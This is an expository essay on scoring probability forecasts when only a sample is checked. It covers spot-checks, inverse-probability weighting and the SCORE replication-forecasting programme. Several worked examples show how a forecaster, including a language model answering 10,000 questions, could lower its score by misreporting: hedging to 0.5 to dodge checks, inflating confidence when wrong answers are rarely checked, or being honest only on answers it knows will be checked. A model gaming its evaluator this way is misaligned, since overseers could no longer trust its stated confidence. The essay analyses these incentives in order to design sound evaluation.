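# Scoring only a sample of predictions: random spot-checks, inverse-probability weights and honest forecasts

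## Proper scoring rules and predictions that are never checked

A scoring rule is a formula that turns a probability forecast and the outcome into a number that people can use to pay, rank or train forecasters. Meteorologists developed such rules to grade rain forecasts, and economists, psychologists and machine-learning researchers now use them too. Under a well-designed rule, a forecaster gets the best average score by stating an honest probability. But every rule needs an outcome, and outcomes can be expensive or impossible to get.

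Suppose a language model answers 10,000 questions and gives a probability that each answer is right, but people have time to check only 500. To check a prediction, they obtain a trusted outcome or human judgement and score the prediction against it, which can be slow. For *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) hired an expert forecaster to establish what had happened on 100 forecasting questions, which took an average of 13 minutes per question even with AI assistance. At that pace, 500 checks take about 108 hours and all 10,000 about 2,170. The other 9,500 answers will therefore never be scored. Does the model still do best by giving honest probabilities on all 10,000? And are the 500 scores a fair guide to the rest?

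### Why honesty gives the best expected score

A probability report is a number r between 0 and 1 that a forecaster gives for some event, here the event that an answer is right. The outcome y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A scoring rule assigns a number to every pair of report and outcome. Some work treats this number as a reward, including *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005). Most recent work treats it as a penalty, according to the review *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025). From here on, the number is a penalty, so lower is better.

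Let p be the probability the forecaster really believes. A rule is proper if, for every p, reporting r = p gives an expected loss at least as low as any other report. It is strictly proper if every other report gives a higher expected loss. The distinction matters because a rule that gives every report a score of zero is proper, but gives the forecaster no reason to report p.

The Brier loss is the squared difference between report and outcome, (r − y)². It is strictly proper, and the proof takes two lines. With probability p the event happens and the loss is (1 − r)²; with probability 1 − p it does not and the loss is r². So

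expected loss = p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r²
= p(1 − p) + (r − p)².

The first term does not contain r, so the forecaster cannot change it. The second is zero when r = p and positive otherwise.

Suppose the forecaster believes an answer has a 70% chance of being right. The expected loss is 0.21 if they report 0.7, 0.25 if they report 0.9, and 0.30 if they claim certainty. The extra loss is always the square of the gap between the reported probability and the believed one, so the rule penalizes large misreports heavily and small ones very little. Reporting 0.72 instead of 0.70 adds only 0.0004 to the expected loss.

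Other penalties that look just as reasonable fail this test. The teaching notes *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026) give the example of the absolute difference between report and outcome. Its expected value is linear in the report r, so the best report is always 0 or 1. A forecaster who believes the probability is 0.7 expects a loss of 0.42 from reporting 0.7 but only 0.30 from reporting 1.

Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, which introduced the Brier loss, complained that weather forecasters might end up "hedging" or "playing the system", because working out how a forecast would score was often easier than working out the weather. He wanted a verification scheme that would influence the forecaster "in no undesirable way". His example had ten forecasts and three days of rain. A forecaster who couldn't tell one day from another would do best by saying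 0.3 every time, which would score 0.42. Saying 0.2 every time would score 0.44, and the actual forecasts scored 0.19. Brier added up the squared errors for "rain" and for "no rain", so his numbers are twice the Brier loss defined above. Halved, the scores for the two constant forecasts are 0.21 and 0.22, which match the formula's 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 for always saying 0.3 and 0.21 + 0.1² = 0.22 for always saying 0.2.

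Waghmare and Ziegel note that multiplying a proper loss by a positive constant, or adding an amount that depends only on the outcome, does not change the best report. A fixed chance of being scored multiplies the expected loss by such a constant, so it doesn't change the best report either.

The other is the assumption that the forecaster always wants the best expected score. Waggoner (2017) makes it in *Proper Scoring Rules and Prediction Markets*, which treats the score as a payment. People and companies sometimes want something else, such as first place. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, imagine a forecaster in 2023 who gives even odds on the next US presidential election and faces a benchmark full of questions about American politics in 2025. The forecaster could pick one winner and answer every other question as if that guess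 were right, for a 50% chance of an excellent total score. This worsens the expected score but raises the chance of topping a leaderboard, so a proper rule does not deter a forecaster who wants first place.

### What a language model's probability refers to

The word "belief" needs some care for the model with 10,000 answers. Once the model has given an answer, that answer is either right or wrong, so in one sense its probability of being right is already 0 or 1. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) note in a footnote to *Beyond Binary Rewards* that a predictor with limited information or computation can still be uncertain about a settled fact, which seems to be all the theory needs.

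Their paper also shows why it is useful to score a model's confidence. Developers commonly train reasoning models with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess then gets the same reward as a well-founded answer, and a wrong answer gets the same reward as declining to answer, so there is no penalty for guessing with full confidence. Damani and colleagues had the model state a confidence with each answer and subtracted the Brier loss of that confidence from the reward. If an answer has probability p of being right and the model reports p, the expected reward is p − p(1 − p), which is p². A likelier answer therefore has a higher expected reward, so the model can't gain by giving answers that are surely wrong, with a confidence of zero, to keep the Brier loss down. On questions that require combining several facts, the average gap between stated confidence and actual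 accuracy fell from 0.37 under the ordinary reward to 0.03, while accuracy was nearly the same (62.1% against 63.0%).

A proper scoring rule makes the honest report optimal, but it does not determine how close a given training run will get to that report. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained forecasting models under five different proper rules. The resulting models differed in calibration (how closely stated probabilities match actual frequencies) and in the make-up of their errors.

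### Why outcomes go unchecked

The most obvious reason predictions go unchecked is that checking them can take too much time or money. Replicating a scientific study, for example, is slow. In *Proper Scoring Rules from Contracts to Markets*, Wang and Yu (2026) cite SCORE, a research programme that collected forecasts on whether some 3,000 studies would replicate. Its organisers knew that only a small fraction of those replications would ever be attempted.

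Some decisions make it impossible to observe the predicted outcome. In the standard example from *The Selective Labels Problem*, a judge who keeps a defendant in jail never learns whether that defendant would have turned up for trial. The difficulty is worse when the forecasts themselves guide the decision. In *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, Chen, Kash and colleagues consider experts who predict the effect of each possible action before someone picks one. Only the predictions about the chosen action can be scored, because no amount of spending can reveal what the other actions would have done.

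Predictions can also go unchecked because records are missing. Bosse and colleagues had an expert settle 100 questions by hand, and three had no usable answer. A US government shutdown had halted data collection for one, and the designated sources for the other two did not publish the figures the questions relied on.

### When the gaps are harmless and when they are ruinous

The process that chooses which predictions to check, called the selection, matters more than the number left unchecked. A prediction's check probability is the chance that the selection picks it.

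Bosse and colleagues had 1,499 questions that an AI system had resolved automatically, and they drew 100 uniformly at random for an expert to check. The expert found four mistakes, from which they estimated that the system's error rate was 4.9%, with a 95% interval from 1.6% to 9.8%. The interval is wide because the sample is small, but there is no reason to think the estimate is biased in either direction. Statisticians describe the unchecked cases as missing completely at random. As the textbook chapter *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* explains, this means that every case had the same probability of being missing, so the causes of the missingness are unrelated to the data.

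Hospitals do not test patients at random, and Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, show that models trained on tested patients can fail on untested ones. They studied emergency patients who might have had a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart, a diagnosis that only an invasive catheter examination can confirm. Doctors performed that examination in 2,437 of the hospital visits, and in another 65,854 the patient had neither the examination nor a stress test. The researchers took three existing models that read electrocardiograms and trained them further on the examined patients to predict who would go on to receive a stent or bypass surgery. They measured success by AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a random patient who has the outcome above a random patient who does not. Random guessing scores 0.5. The models scored 0.740 to 0.770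 among examined patients. Among the untested they scored 0.381 to 0.478, so more often than not they ranked a patient who came to harm below one who did not.

The comparison is imperfect because nobody knows which untested patients had the disease, so the researchers used major cardiac events in the following 30 days as a substitute outcome. Their simulation gives clearer evidence because they knew every probability and could exclude estimation error. They made 70% of the disease invisible on the electrocardiogram. When testing was random, the risk score stayed informative about untested patients. As testing came to depend more on clinical signs missing from the model's inputs, the score's AUROC among the untested fell below 0.5, eventually to 0.38, even though the score was a perfect estimate of risk among the tested.

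A doctor who sees a normal-looking electrocardiogram orders the invasive examination only if something else is alarming, such as the symptoms or a blood test. Among patients who have the examination, a normal electrocardiogram is therefore associated with disease, and a model trained on those patients learns to predict a higher risk when the electrocardiogram is normal.

The way questions are selected can also reveal their answers. Developers who want quick results often test a forecasting model on questions that have already resolved. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a 2021 question, "Will Queen Elizabeth live to be 100?" A tester in 2025 can include it only because the answer is known to be no. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so "yes" could not yet have been confirmed. A model with access to the test date can therefore infer the answer without forecasting. In one published dataset,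 at least 3.8% of the questions had resolved early in this way, and in another, at least 10% were trivial for anyone who knew when they had to resolve.

### A score as an incentive and as a measurement

Scores have two easily confused uses, which Gneiting and Raftery call elicitation and evaluation. In elicitation, the score is an incentive that rewards the report with the best expected score, given the forecaster's beliefs about the question. Properness is a claim about this incentive. In evaluation, the score is an estimate of how good the forecaster is overall, usually the average loss across all the predictions.

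Giving the better forecaster an expected advantage takes much less checking than detecting that advantage in the data. Suppose answers of a certain kind are right 70% of the time, and one forecaster reports 0.7 for each while another reports 0.6. By the formula above, the first has an expected advantage of 0.01 on every scored answer, even if people check only one. The advantage is much harder to see in the data, because chance moves the score difference on a single answer by much more than 0.01. With 100 checked answers, the expected gap is only about as large as its standard error, and with 500 it is a little under two and a half times as large.

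A measurement can also be wrong when every report is honest, because some questions are easier than others. Suppose the model is right to give half of its 10,000 answers a probability of 0.95 and the other half 0.5. Its expected loss is 0.0475 on the first kind and 0.25 on the second, averaging about 0.149. If the checkers happen to pick 500 answers that are all of the first kind, they will measure a loss of about 0.0475, less than a third of the true average. Gneiting and Raftery warn that average scores are directly comparable only if they refer to exactly the same set of situations.

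Making a score easier to interpret can weaken the incentive to forecast honestly. Meteorologists often turn an average score into a "skill score" by rescaling it against a simple reference forecast, such as the historical frequency of rain, so that 0 means no better than the reference and 1 means perfect. Gneiting and Raftery point out that such skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying rule is proper, though for the Brier loss the gain from hedging becomes negligible as the number of independent forecasts grows.

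When some predictions are more likely to be checked than others, the usual correction is to weight each checked prediction so that it also represents similar ones that nobody checked. If people check one in twenty ordinary answers and one in two medical ones, each checked ordinary answer counts twenty times and each checked medical answer twice. Weighting can't correct for a kind of answer that has no chance of being checked, because there are no checked answers of that kind to weight. The weights also have to reflect what actually determined which predictions were checked. In the simulation by Schubert and colleagues, weights based on the true selection probabilities, which depended partly on clinical signs hidden from the model, brought the risk score back above chance among the untested. Weights based only on what the model could see did not prevent the reversal.

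## One set of answers, six ways of choosing what to check

Each of the same 10,000 answers has a reported probability r and a believed probability p. The model gets the Brier loss for each answer the checkers pick and no loss for the rest. The best r minimizes the model's expected total loss, so it depends on how the checkers choose. When p is 0.5, the best r is 0.5 under some methods and 0.75 under another.

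### Uniform random checks

Suppose the checkers wait until all the reports are in and then draw 500 answers by lottery. Every answer has a check probability of c = 0.05, whatever the report and whatever the truth. The expected loss on one answer is

c × [p(1 − p) + (r − p)²].

The bracket is the expected Brier loss when people check every prediction. The constant c doesn't change which report is best, so the best report is still r = p. The same is true of any other strictly proper rule, as long as the draw is independent of the report and the outcome.

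When the sample is fixed at exactly 500 answers, picking one makes each of the others slightly less likely to be picked. This is harmless because the expected total is the sum of the answers' expected losses, and each of those depends only on that answer's own chance of being picked.

The incentive to report honestly does get weaker. A forecaster who believes 0.4 expects a loss of 0.012 from reporting 0.4 and 0.0125 from reporting 0.5. That gap of 0.0005 would be 0.01 if every answer were checked. If the forecaster gains by giving customers the confident answers they like, a much smaller gain is now enough to make misreporting worthwhile. Multiplying every score by 20 restores the full incentive.

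Unchecked answers can all receive any fixed score, not just zero, but that score must not depend on the report. Meir, Wagner and Ben-Porat (2026), in *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification*, imagine a home exam in which students report their own expected grades and the teacher can retest only some of them. Suppose the teacher retests half at random and rewards them by a proper scoring rule, 2sr − r², where r is the claimed grade and s is the retest result. The other half simply receive the grade they claimed. A student whose true expected grade is t then does best by claiming t + 0.5, so one who expects 0.4 claims 0.9. Exaggerating raises the expected reward even though the retests are assigned fairly, because the reward for an unchecked student rises with the claim.

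### Checks that depend on the report

Checkers may want to concentrate on the answers that look doubtful. Suppose they check every report below 0.5 and one in five of the rest. A forecaster who believes 0.4 expects a Brier loss of 0.24 from reporting 0.4. Reporting 0.5 gives a loss of 0.25 whether the answer is right or wrong, but the checkers look only one time in five, so the expected loss is 0.05.

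Reporting 0.5 has the same expected penalty, 0.05, for every belief. For a belief p under 0.5, an honest report has an expected penalty of p(1 − p), which is less than 0.05 only when p is below about 0.053. A forecaster therefore does best by reporting 0.5 for every belief between about 0.053 and 0.5, and readers can't tell an answer that is very unlikely to be right from one with an even chance.

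Ranking forecasters by their average loss among checked answers, instead of their total, does not solve the problem. Suppose a forecaster has 1,000 answers with a belief of 0.4 and 1,000 with a belief of 0.9. If the reports are honest, the checkers look at all of the first group and about 200 of the second, for an average loss of 0.215. If the forecaster instead reports 0.5 for the first group, the checkers look at about 200 of each, and the average falls to 0.17 because most of the hard questions go unchecked.

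Under uniform checks, adding a constant to every score doesn't affect the incentive, because it adds the same expected amount to every report. When the chance of a check depends on the report, adding a constant can reverse the incentive. Suppose the scorer pays a reward of 1 minus the Brier loss for each checked answer, and nothing for an unchecked one. A forecaster who believes 0.4 now expects 0.76 from reporting honestly and only 0.15 from reporting 0.5. But one who believes 0.9 expects 0.182 from reporting honestly and about 0.742 from reporting 0.49. Even a forecaster who is certain that an answer is right does better by reporting 0.49 than 1. Because a check now brings a reward instead of a loss, everyone with a belief above 0.5 reports just under 0.5.

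A forecaster can also gain by misreporting a forecast that is never scored. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, adapt an example in which an event has a 50% chance under one action and a 25% chance under another. The decision-maker takes the action with the higher reported chance, and only the forecast for that action can be scored. If the forecaster is honest, the decision-maker takes the first action, and the forecaster's expected Brier loss is 0.25. If the forecaster instead reports 20% for the first action and the true 25% for the second, the decision-maker takes the second action, whose outcome is easier to predict, and the expected loss falls to about 0.19.

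Some schemes that use the reports to choose what to check do work, but they rely on a kind of evidence that probability forecasts lack. Meir and colleagues show that if a retest reveals a student's grade exactly, the teacher can set a cutoff, say 0.5, and give that grade without a retest to everyone who claims less. A higher claim brings a retest with probability (claim − cutoff)/claim, and anyone caught lying gets zero. A student who falsely claims 0.8 faces a retest 37.5% of the time and so expects 0.625 × 0.8 = 0.5, which is no more than the student could get by telling the truth. Meir and colleagues calculate from the distribution of American SAT scores that a teacher could retest only 20% of students and overstate grades by less than 5% on average. But a single outcome never exposes a false probability. If someone believes an answer has a 0.4 chance of being right and reports 0.5, the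 answer will turn out right or wrong, and either result is consistent with an honest report of 0.5.

### Checks that depend on the outcome

Right answers can be easier to settle than wrong ones. A checker who searches for a source will often find one for a true claim, whereas for a false claim there may be nothing to find, and the checker gives up. Suppose the checkers reach a verdict on 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. The expected loss is

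0.9p(1 − r)² + 0.3(1 − p)r²,

and the report that minimizes it is

r = 0.9p / [0.9p + 0.3(1 − p)].

For a belief of 0.5, the formula gives a report of 0.75. The expected penalty is 0.15 for reporting the honest 0.5 and 0.1125 for reporting the inflated 0.75. The formula multiplies the odds by three, the ratio of the two check rates, so a belief of 0.1 becomes a report of 0.25 and a belief of 0.9 becomes a report of 0.96.

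The figure of 0.75 is also the share of right answers among those that the checkers settle. Out of 10,000 answers with a belief of 0.5, they would confirm 4,500 right ones and refute 1,500 wrong ones. A model fitted to these 6,000 answers would learn to report 0.75 even without strategic reporting, because three quarters of them were right.

The same formula holds for forecasts of quantities. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) cites the general result that multiplying a proper score by a weight that depends on the outcome makes it improper. The best forecast is then proportional to the weight times the forecaster's real belief. The dilemma in the title arises when the public looks at forecasts only after a disaster. The check rate for a calm year is zero, so the best report of the chance of disaster is 1, whatever the forecaster believes. In 2012, an Italian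 court convicted six scientists and an official for not warning the public before the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people. Italy's Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in 2015. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (Tichy, 2023) gives the example of an economist who predicts a crash every year. Nobody asks about the forecast while the economy does well, but when a crash comes, the economist gets interviews and book sales.

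Lerch and colleagues measured the effect in a simulation with 10,000 observations, each drawn from a bell curve whose centre varied from case to case. One forecaster knew the centre, and another, the "extremist", also knew it but added 2.5 to every forecast, a gross error when the observations had a standard deviation of 1. Over all cases, the mean squared error was 0.67 for the first forecaster and 6.96 for the extremist. Among the largest 5% of observations, the extremist scored better, with an error of 1.61 against 2.12. Scoring full probability distributions with a proper rule gave the same reversal. The reversal disappeared when the centre predicted the observation well enough, so the dilemma is worst where prediction is hard.

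Lerch and colleagues recommend proper scores that emphasize extreme values without scoring only the cases with extreme outcomes. One such score takes every case and adds up the Brier losses for questions such as "will the value exceed z?" over high values of z only. The perfect forecaster's loss is then 0.018 and the extremist's is 0.575. The method suits an evaluator who has every outcome and cares more about some of them, but it doesn't help a checker who has no outcome for most cases.

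Selecting by outcome distorts measurement as well as incentives. Tichy considers a supermarket that predicts average sales for each item. Every item that sold nothing had a forecast above zero, so a manager who looks only at those items will find that all the forecasts were too high, even if they were perfectly calibrated. Tichy advises grouping items by forecast instead and comparing each group's forecast with its average sales. Selecting by report avoids the bias in the same way. If the checkers look at a random fifth of all answers reported at 0.5, the share that are right is an unbiased estimate for that whole group. The reports are still dishonest, so a method can measure calibration at each report well and still create bad incentives.

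The test questions that resolved early are an accidental case of selection by outcome. One dataset included the question "Will Sudan experience a civil war before 2036?" and had a cut-off of January 2024. Only a yes could have settled the question by then, so a no had zero probability of being checked, and the best forecast to report was a probability of 1 for yes. Paleka and colleagues mention a partial fix from earlier work, which is to add slightly altered versions of the questions that have the opposite answer.

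### Checks that depend on something the forecaster can see

Suppose the checkers look at half of the medical answers and one in twenty of the others, and the model can identify which answers are medical. Within each topic, the check probability is constant, at 0.5 or 0.05, so the argument for uniform checks applies to each topic separately. Honest reports are therefore still best, even without weighting.

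The rewards for effort are no longer equal, though. Suppose the model believes an answer has a 0.5 probability of being correct, and research would move that belief to 0.3 or 0.7 with equal chance. The research would reduce the expected Brier loss from 0.25 to 0.21, a gain of 0.04. Multiplying by the probability of a check leaves a gain of 0.02 on a medical answer and 0.002 on any other. If the effort of doing the research is equivalent to a loss of 0.01, the model will do it only for medical answers, even though it would be worth doing for all of them if every answer counted in full. The model will still report its beliefs about the other answers honestly, but those beliefs will be ill-informed.

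The same imbalance can affect a model's fit. Gneiting and Raftery note that, with enough data, minimizing an average proper loss leads to the true parameters of a statistical model. This assumes the model can represent the true probabilities. A model too simple to fit both topics well will fit the heavily checked topic better.

The average loss among checked answers is also biased, because too many of them are medical. If 1,000 of the 10,000 answers are medical, with an expected loss of 0.21, and the rest have an expected loss of 0.09, the true average is 0.102, but the checked answers average about 0.153.

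### Checks that depend on something hidden from the forecaster

Now suppose there are two equally common types of question that the model cannot distinguish. It is right 80% of the time on the first type and 20% on the second, so its honest report is 0.5 for every question. The checkers can distinguish the types, and they check 90% of the first and 10% of the second.

A right answer is of the first type four times out of five, so its overall chance of being checked is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. A wrong answer's chance is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26. Any report therefore has the same expected loss as it would under selection by outcome with check rates of 74% and 26%, even though the checkers never looked at an outcome before choosing. A report of 0.74 has the lowest expected loss, 0.096, compared with 0.125 for an honest 0.5.

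This is the danger in the hospital data, where doctors ordered tests because of symptoms that were not among the electrocardiogram models' inputs. The difference between the checkers' knowledge and the forecaster's matters more than what the checkers knew. If the model were given the type of question, it would report 0.8 or 0.2, and the uneven check rates would not distort either report.

### Dividing by the check probability

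Let C be 1 if the checkers pick an answer and 0 if they don't, and let L be the loss the answer would get if checked. Let π be the check probability given everything that influenced the choice, which may include the report, the outcome and the type of question. The weighted score is C × L/π. With the report, outcome and type held fixed, its expected value is

π × (L/π) + (1 − π) × 0 = L.

The check probability cancels, so averaging over the possible outcomes and types gives the expected loss from checking everything. Honest forecasts minimize that loss under any proper scoring rule. Boeken and colleagues prove the corresponding result for forecasts about several possible actions and credit the method to work on decision markets by Chen, Kash and colleagues.

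The table applies the identity to the three cases in which an honest report did not get the best score. In each pair of rows, the second report gets the best score when no weights are used.

| What the checks depend on | Belief | Report | Expected loss, unweighted | Expected loss, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The report | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| The report | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| The outcome | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
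| The outcome | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.1125 | 0.3125 |
| A hidden feature | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| A hidden feature | 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.096 | 0.308 |

When the checks depend on the report, each checked answer reported at 0.5 or more counts five times, which cancels the advantage of being checked only one time in five. Adding a constant to the score before dividing by the probability of a check is harmless again, because the constant's expected value is now the same for every report. With the hidden feature, the scorer divides by 0.9 or 0.1 depending on the type of question, so the scorer has to know the type, though the forecaster doesn't.

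Weights also help when the model would be honest without them. With weights, the research is worth 0.04 on both medical and other answers, so the model will do it for both. The weighted sum of the checked losses, divided by 10,000, has an expected value of 0.102, the true average. But weights also make scores noisier, because a few checked answers with large weights can dominate a score.

The weights must come from each answer's actual probability of being checked. In the outcome example, the overall check rate is 60% when half the answers are right, but dividing every score by 0.6 scales them all equally and leaves the best report at 0.75. If the scorer believes that 60% of wrong answers get a verdict when only 30% do, the best report falls to 0.67 instead of the honest 0.5.

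Every check probability must also be above zero, a requirement known as positivity or full support. If the checkers skip all reports of 0.5 or more, those reports incur no loss, with or without weights. If they never settle a wrong answer, the weighted loss is p(1 − r)², and the best report is 1. For decision markets, full support is necessary as well as sufficient.

Other repairs work in particular cases. *Weighted scoring rules and hypothesis testing* (Holzmann and Klar, 2017) proves that a score weighted by outcome becomes proper again if the scorer first adjusts the forecast by the same weights. In the outcome example, the scorer would convert a report of 0.5 into 0.75 and then calculate the Brier loss of 0.75, so the forecaster can report 0.5 without adjusting it. The scorer needs to know only the ratio of the two check rates, which in this example is that right answers are three times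 as likely as wrong ones to get a verdict. This repair also fails when wrong answers are never checked, because every report above zero turns into 1.

For checks that depend on the report, Meir and colleagues choose the payments so that their average is a proper score. The teacher retests a student with a probability equal to the claimed grade r, pays r + 0.25 if there is no retest, and pays 2s − 0.75 if there is one. The average for a student with true expected grade t is

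0.25 + t² − (r − t)²,

which is highest at r = t. The scheme avoids very large weights but has its own costs. Students at the very top and bottom receive 0.25 too much on average, a retested student can end up with −0.75, and if abilities are evenly spread the teacher still has to retest half the class.

### When the forecaster knows which answers will be checked

This version changes only the timing of the plain lottery. The checkers draw their 500 answers and give the model the list before it makes its reports. On those 500, the model faces the full Brier loss and does best by reporting honestly. On the other 9,500, the loss is zero whatever it reports, so an honest report scores the same as any other.

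Weighting cannot fix this. Dividing by 0.05 counts each checked answer twenty times, but a larger loss on checked answers gives the model no reason to be honest about the others. The proof above averaged over the draw with the report held fixed. A model with access to the list can give one report if an answer is on it and another if it isn't, so that average no longer describes any choice the model faces. Given the list, each answer's probability of being checked is either 0 or 1, and positivity fails for the 95% of answers where it is 0.

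The measurement fails along with the incentive. Suppose the model believes every answer has a 0.7 chance of being right, but reports 0.7 only on the 500 checked answers and claims certainty on the rest. A scorer would take the checked answers' expected loss of 0.21 as the average for the whole set, when the true average is about 0.296.

Announcing the checks in advance can still make sense when the aim is to encourage effort. Lazear (2004), in *Speeding, Tax Fraud, and Teaching to the Test*, points out that taxpayers may cheat on everything when there are few auditors and the chance of an audit is low. If the authority announces which items it will certainly audit, it probably deters cheating on at least those items. He compares this to telling drivers which stretches of road the police will patrol. In the published version, *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (2006), he concludes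 that schools should announce the exact requirements of a test to students who find learning difficult.

In the research example, secret random checks at a rate of 5% make research that improves the expected loss by 0.04 worth only 0.002 to the model. That is less than the 0.01 of effort the research takes, so the model does none. With an announced list, it does the research for the 500 listed answers and has no reason to be honest about the other 9,500. Proper scoring differs from speeding because a forecaster who already has a belief can usually report it with no extra effort, so even a small secret chance of a check makes honesty the best choice. If the scorer can also multiply the scores by 20, secret checks make the research worthwhile on all 10,000 answers.

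A forecaster may also have only a hint about the draw, such as that some answers have a 50% chance of being checked and others 1%. If the hint carries no information about whether the answers are right, then, as with a visible feature, honesty is still the best policy for both groups, though the forecaster has much less reason to put effort into the second. The incentive for honesty disappears only for answers the forecaster knows won't be checked. Checkers can prevent that by collecting every report before they make the draw.

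## Forecasting research findings when only a sample is checked

The SCORE programme put forecasters in nearly the same position as the model with 10,000 answers, but with about 3,000 published claims and real money. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the military, started it in 2019 to find quick ways of judging claims in the social and behavioural sciences. Replicating a study, which means testing its claim again on new data, is slow. In the comments under Dreber's *You are invited to join Replication Markets* (2019), a member of the project team put the cost of a full replication at about $10,000 and that of a forecast at about $660. At those prices, replicating all 3,000 claims would cost about $30 million, and forecasting them about $2 million.

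Two teams collected forecasts from people. repliCATS had small groups of experts discuss each claim, while Replication Markets ran surveys and prediction markets, in which people buy shares that pay out depending on the outcome. The problem with the market was that most of its shares would never pay anything.

### The announced design

The Center for Open Science, a nonprofit that coordinated the replications, started from about 30,000 articles published in 62 journals between 2009 and 2018. According to *Estimating credibility of science claims* (Gordon, 2021), it drew a stratified random sample of 3,000 papers and took one claim from each. (A stratified sample is drawn separately within groups, such as journals, so that each group keeps its share.) From the 3,000 papers it drew a further stratified sample of 600 that might be checked, without considering which studies would be feasible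 to repeat. It kept this list from the forecasting teams so that they couldn't concentrate on those claims.

In *Replication Markets*, Liu, Gordon and colleagues (2020) expected about 100 direct replications, which collect new data, and about 150 data replications, which run the original analysis on a different existing dataset. Other descriptions of the plan gave different totals. For example, Dreber told forecasters in an invitation that an independent team would randomly choose about 200 claims for testing. The chance that a claim would be checked was therefore between 3% and 8%, depending on the total and on whether data replications counted.

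Liu and colleagues describe a simple version in which every claim has a 5% chance of being tested and the market applies inverse-probability weighting by dividing all payoffs by that chance. A share that would normally pay 1 point if the claim replicates pays 20 points if someone tests the claim and it replicates, and nothing if nobody tests it. A trader who thinks the claim has a 60% chance of replicating would value the share at 0.05 × 0.6 × 20 = 0.6 points, the same as if the claim were certain to be tested.

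The rules that Gordon describes did not divide points by a claim's chance of being tested. A "yes" share earned 1 point if the claim was tested and replicated, a "no" share earned 1 point if it was tested and failed, and shares otherwise earned nothing. If every claim is equally likely to be tested, omitting the division doesn't affect the prizes, because traders split a fixed pool of about $9,000 per monthly round in proportion to their points. Dividing by a chance of 1 in 20, for example, would multiply everyone's points by 20 and leave each trader's part of the pool unchanged.

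A trader could reasonably spend 0.4 points on a share with a 95% chance of being worthless, because traders received 300 points in each round and lost any they did not invest. They therefore had reason to compare a share only with other shares, not with the points they spent on it, and a check probability that is the same for every share cancels out of that comparison.

The chance of being tested cancels out only if traders believe it is the same for every claim. Liu and colleagues worried that traders who knew or guessed which studies would be selected might concentrate on those. Suppose a trader thinks one claim has a 60% chance of replicating when its price is 0.4, and a 5% chance of being tested. Each point buys 2.5 "yes" shares, with an expected payoff of 2.5 × 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.075 points. A second claim has the same price, which the trader thinks is right, but it is a cheap online experiment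 that looks twice as likely to be tested. Each point invested in it has an expected payoff of 2.5 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.1 points. The trader does better by investing in the second claim, even though they have no new information about it, and the first claim's price stays wrong.

The fixed pool creates a smaller distortion by giving traders some reason to favour unpopular bets. When a popular bet wins, many traders gain points, so each point is worth less money. Under Gordon's plan, only about ten claims per round were expected to pay out, so a single result could noticeably change the value of a point.

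Since market prizes had to wait for the replications, Replication Markets also paid monthly prizes for survey answers, which it scored with surrogate scoring. This method builds a stand-in outcome from other people's forecasts, estimates how often that stand-in is wrong, and corrects the score for the errors. The top four forecasters in each batch of ten claims received between $20 and $80, and Liu and colleagues saw participation rise after the prizes began.

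### Who took part

The project opened in August 2019 with twelve questions about overall replication rates in different fields and years. Liu and colleagues report 218 active traders and 1,729 trades in that first round. When they wrote, after two rounds on individual claims, more than 1,500 people were eligible but only about 150 were active. A round could have 300 claims, or roughly two per active trader, and each trader had an average of 1 point to invest per claim.

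Gordon, Viganola and colleagues (2020), in *Are replication rates the same across academic fields?*, report that 80% of the 226 people who completed the opening survey worked in academia, and about a third had been involved in a replication before. Over half said they were interested in psychology, and 44% in economics. Education, political science, and sociology and criminology each interested about a tenth. Some fields were therefore likely to get more expert attention than others, even if forecasters didn't try to guess which findings would be checked.

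### How the checks departed from the random draw

The COVID-19 pandemic delayed the replications, and the main results appeared only in April 2026. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) reports completed replications for 164 papers. Of these, 139 came from the 600 papers drawn at random in the first phase. The other 25 came from a second phase, which added 900 eligible papers.

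The 139 papers tested were 4.6% of the 3,000, close to what forecasters had been told to expect. The mix differed from the plan, with 98 papers tested on newly collected data and 66 on existing data. More importantly, the 139 were not a random sample of the 600. Tyner and colleagues write that "random sampling is lost" at the step where the organisers had to match each paper with a research team that had the expertise, resources and wish to repeat it.

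The table combines their counts with the average forecasts from the opening survey by Gordon and colleagues. The two papers group journals into fields slightly differently, so the rows match only approximately.

| Field | Eligible papers | Replications completed | Share completed | Forecast replication rate | Observed replication rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology | 369 | 58 | 15.7% | 42% | 49% |
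| Business | 294 | 36 | 12.2% | 43% | 47% |
| Economics | 255 | 24 | 9.4% | 58% | 43% |
| Sociology | 198 | 18 | 9.1% | 45% | 51% |
| Education | 172 | 13 | 7.6% | 42% | 63% |
| Political science | 212 | 15 | 7.1% | 49% | 52% |

An eligible psychology paper was more than twice as likely to be tested in a replication as one in political science. This kind of imbalance is easy to correct because each paper's field is known. Of the tested papers, 49.3% replicated successfully, by the common standard of a statistically significant result in the original direction. Weighting each field by its share of eligible papers, instead of its share of completed replications, raises the figure only to 49.9%.

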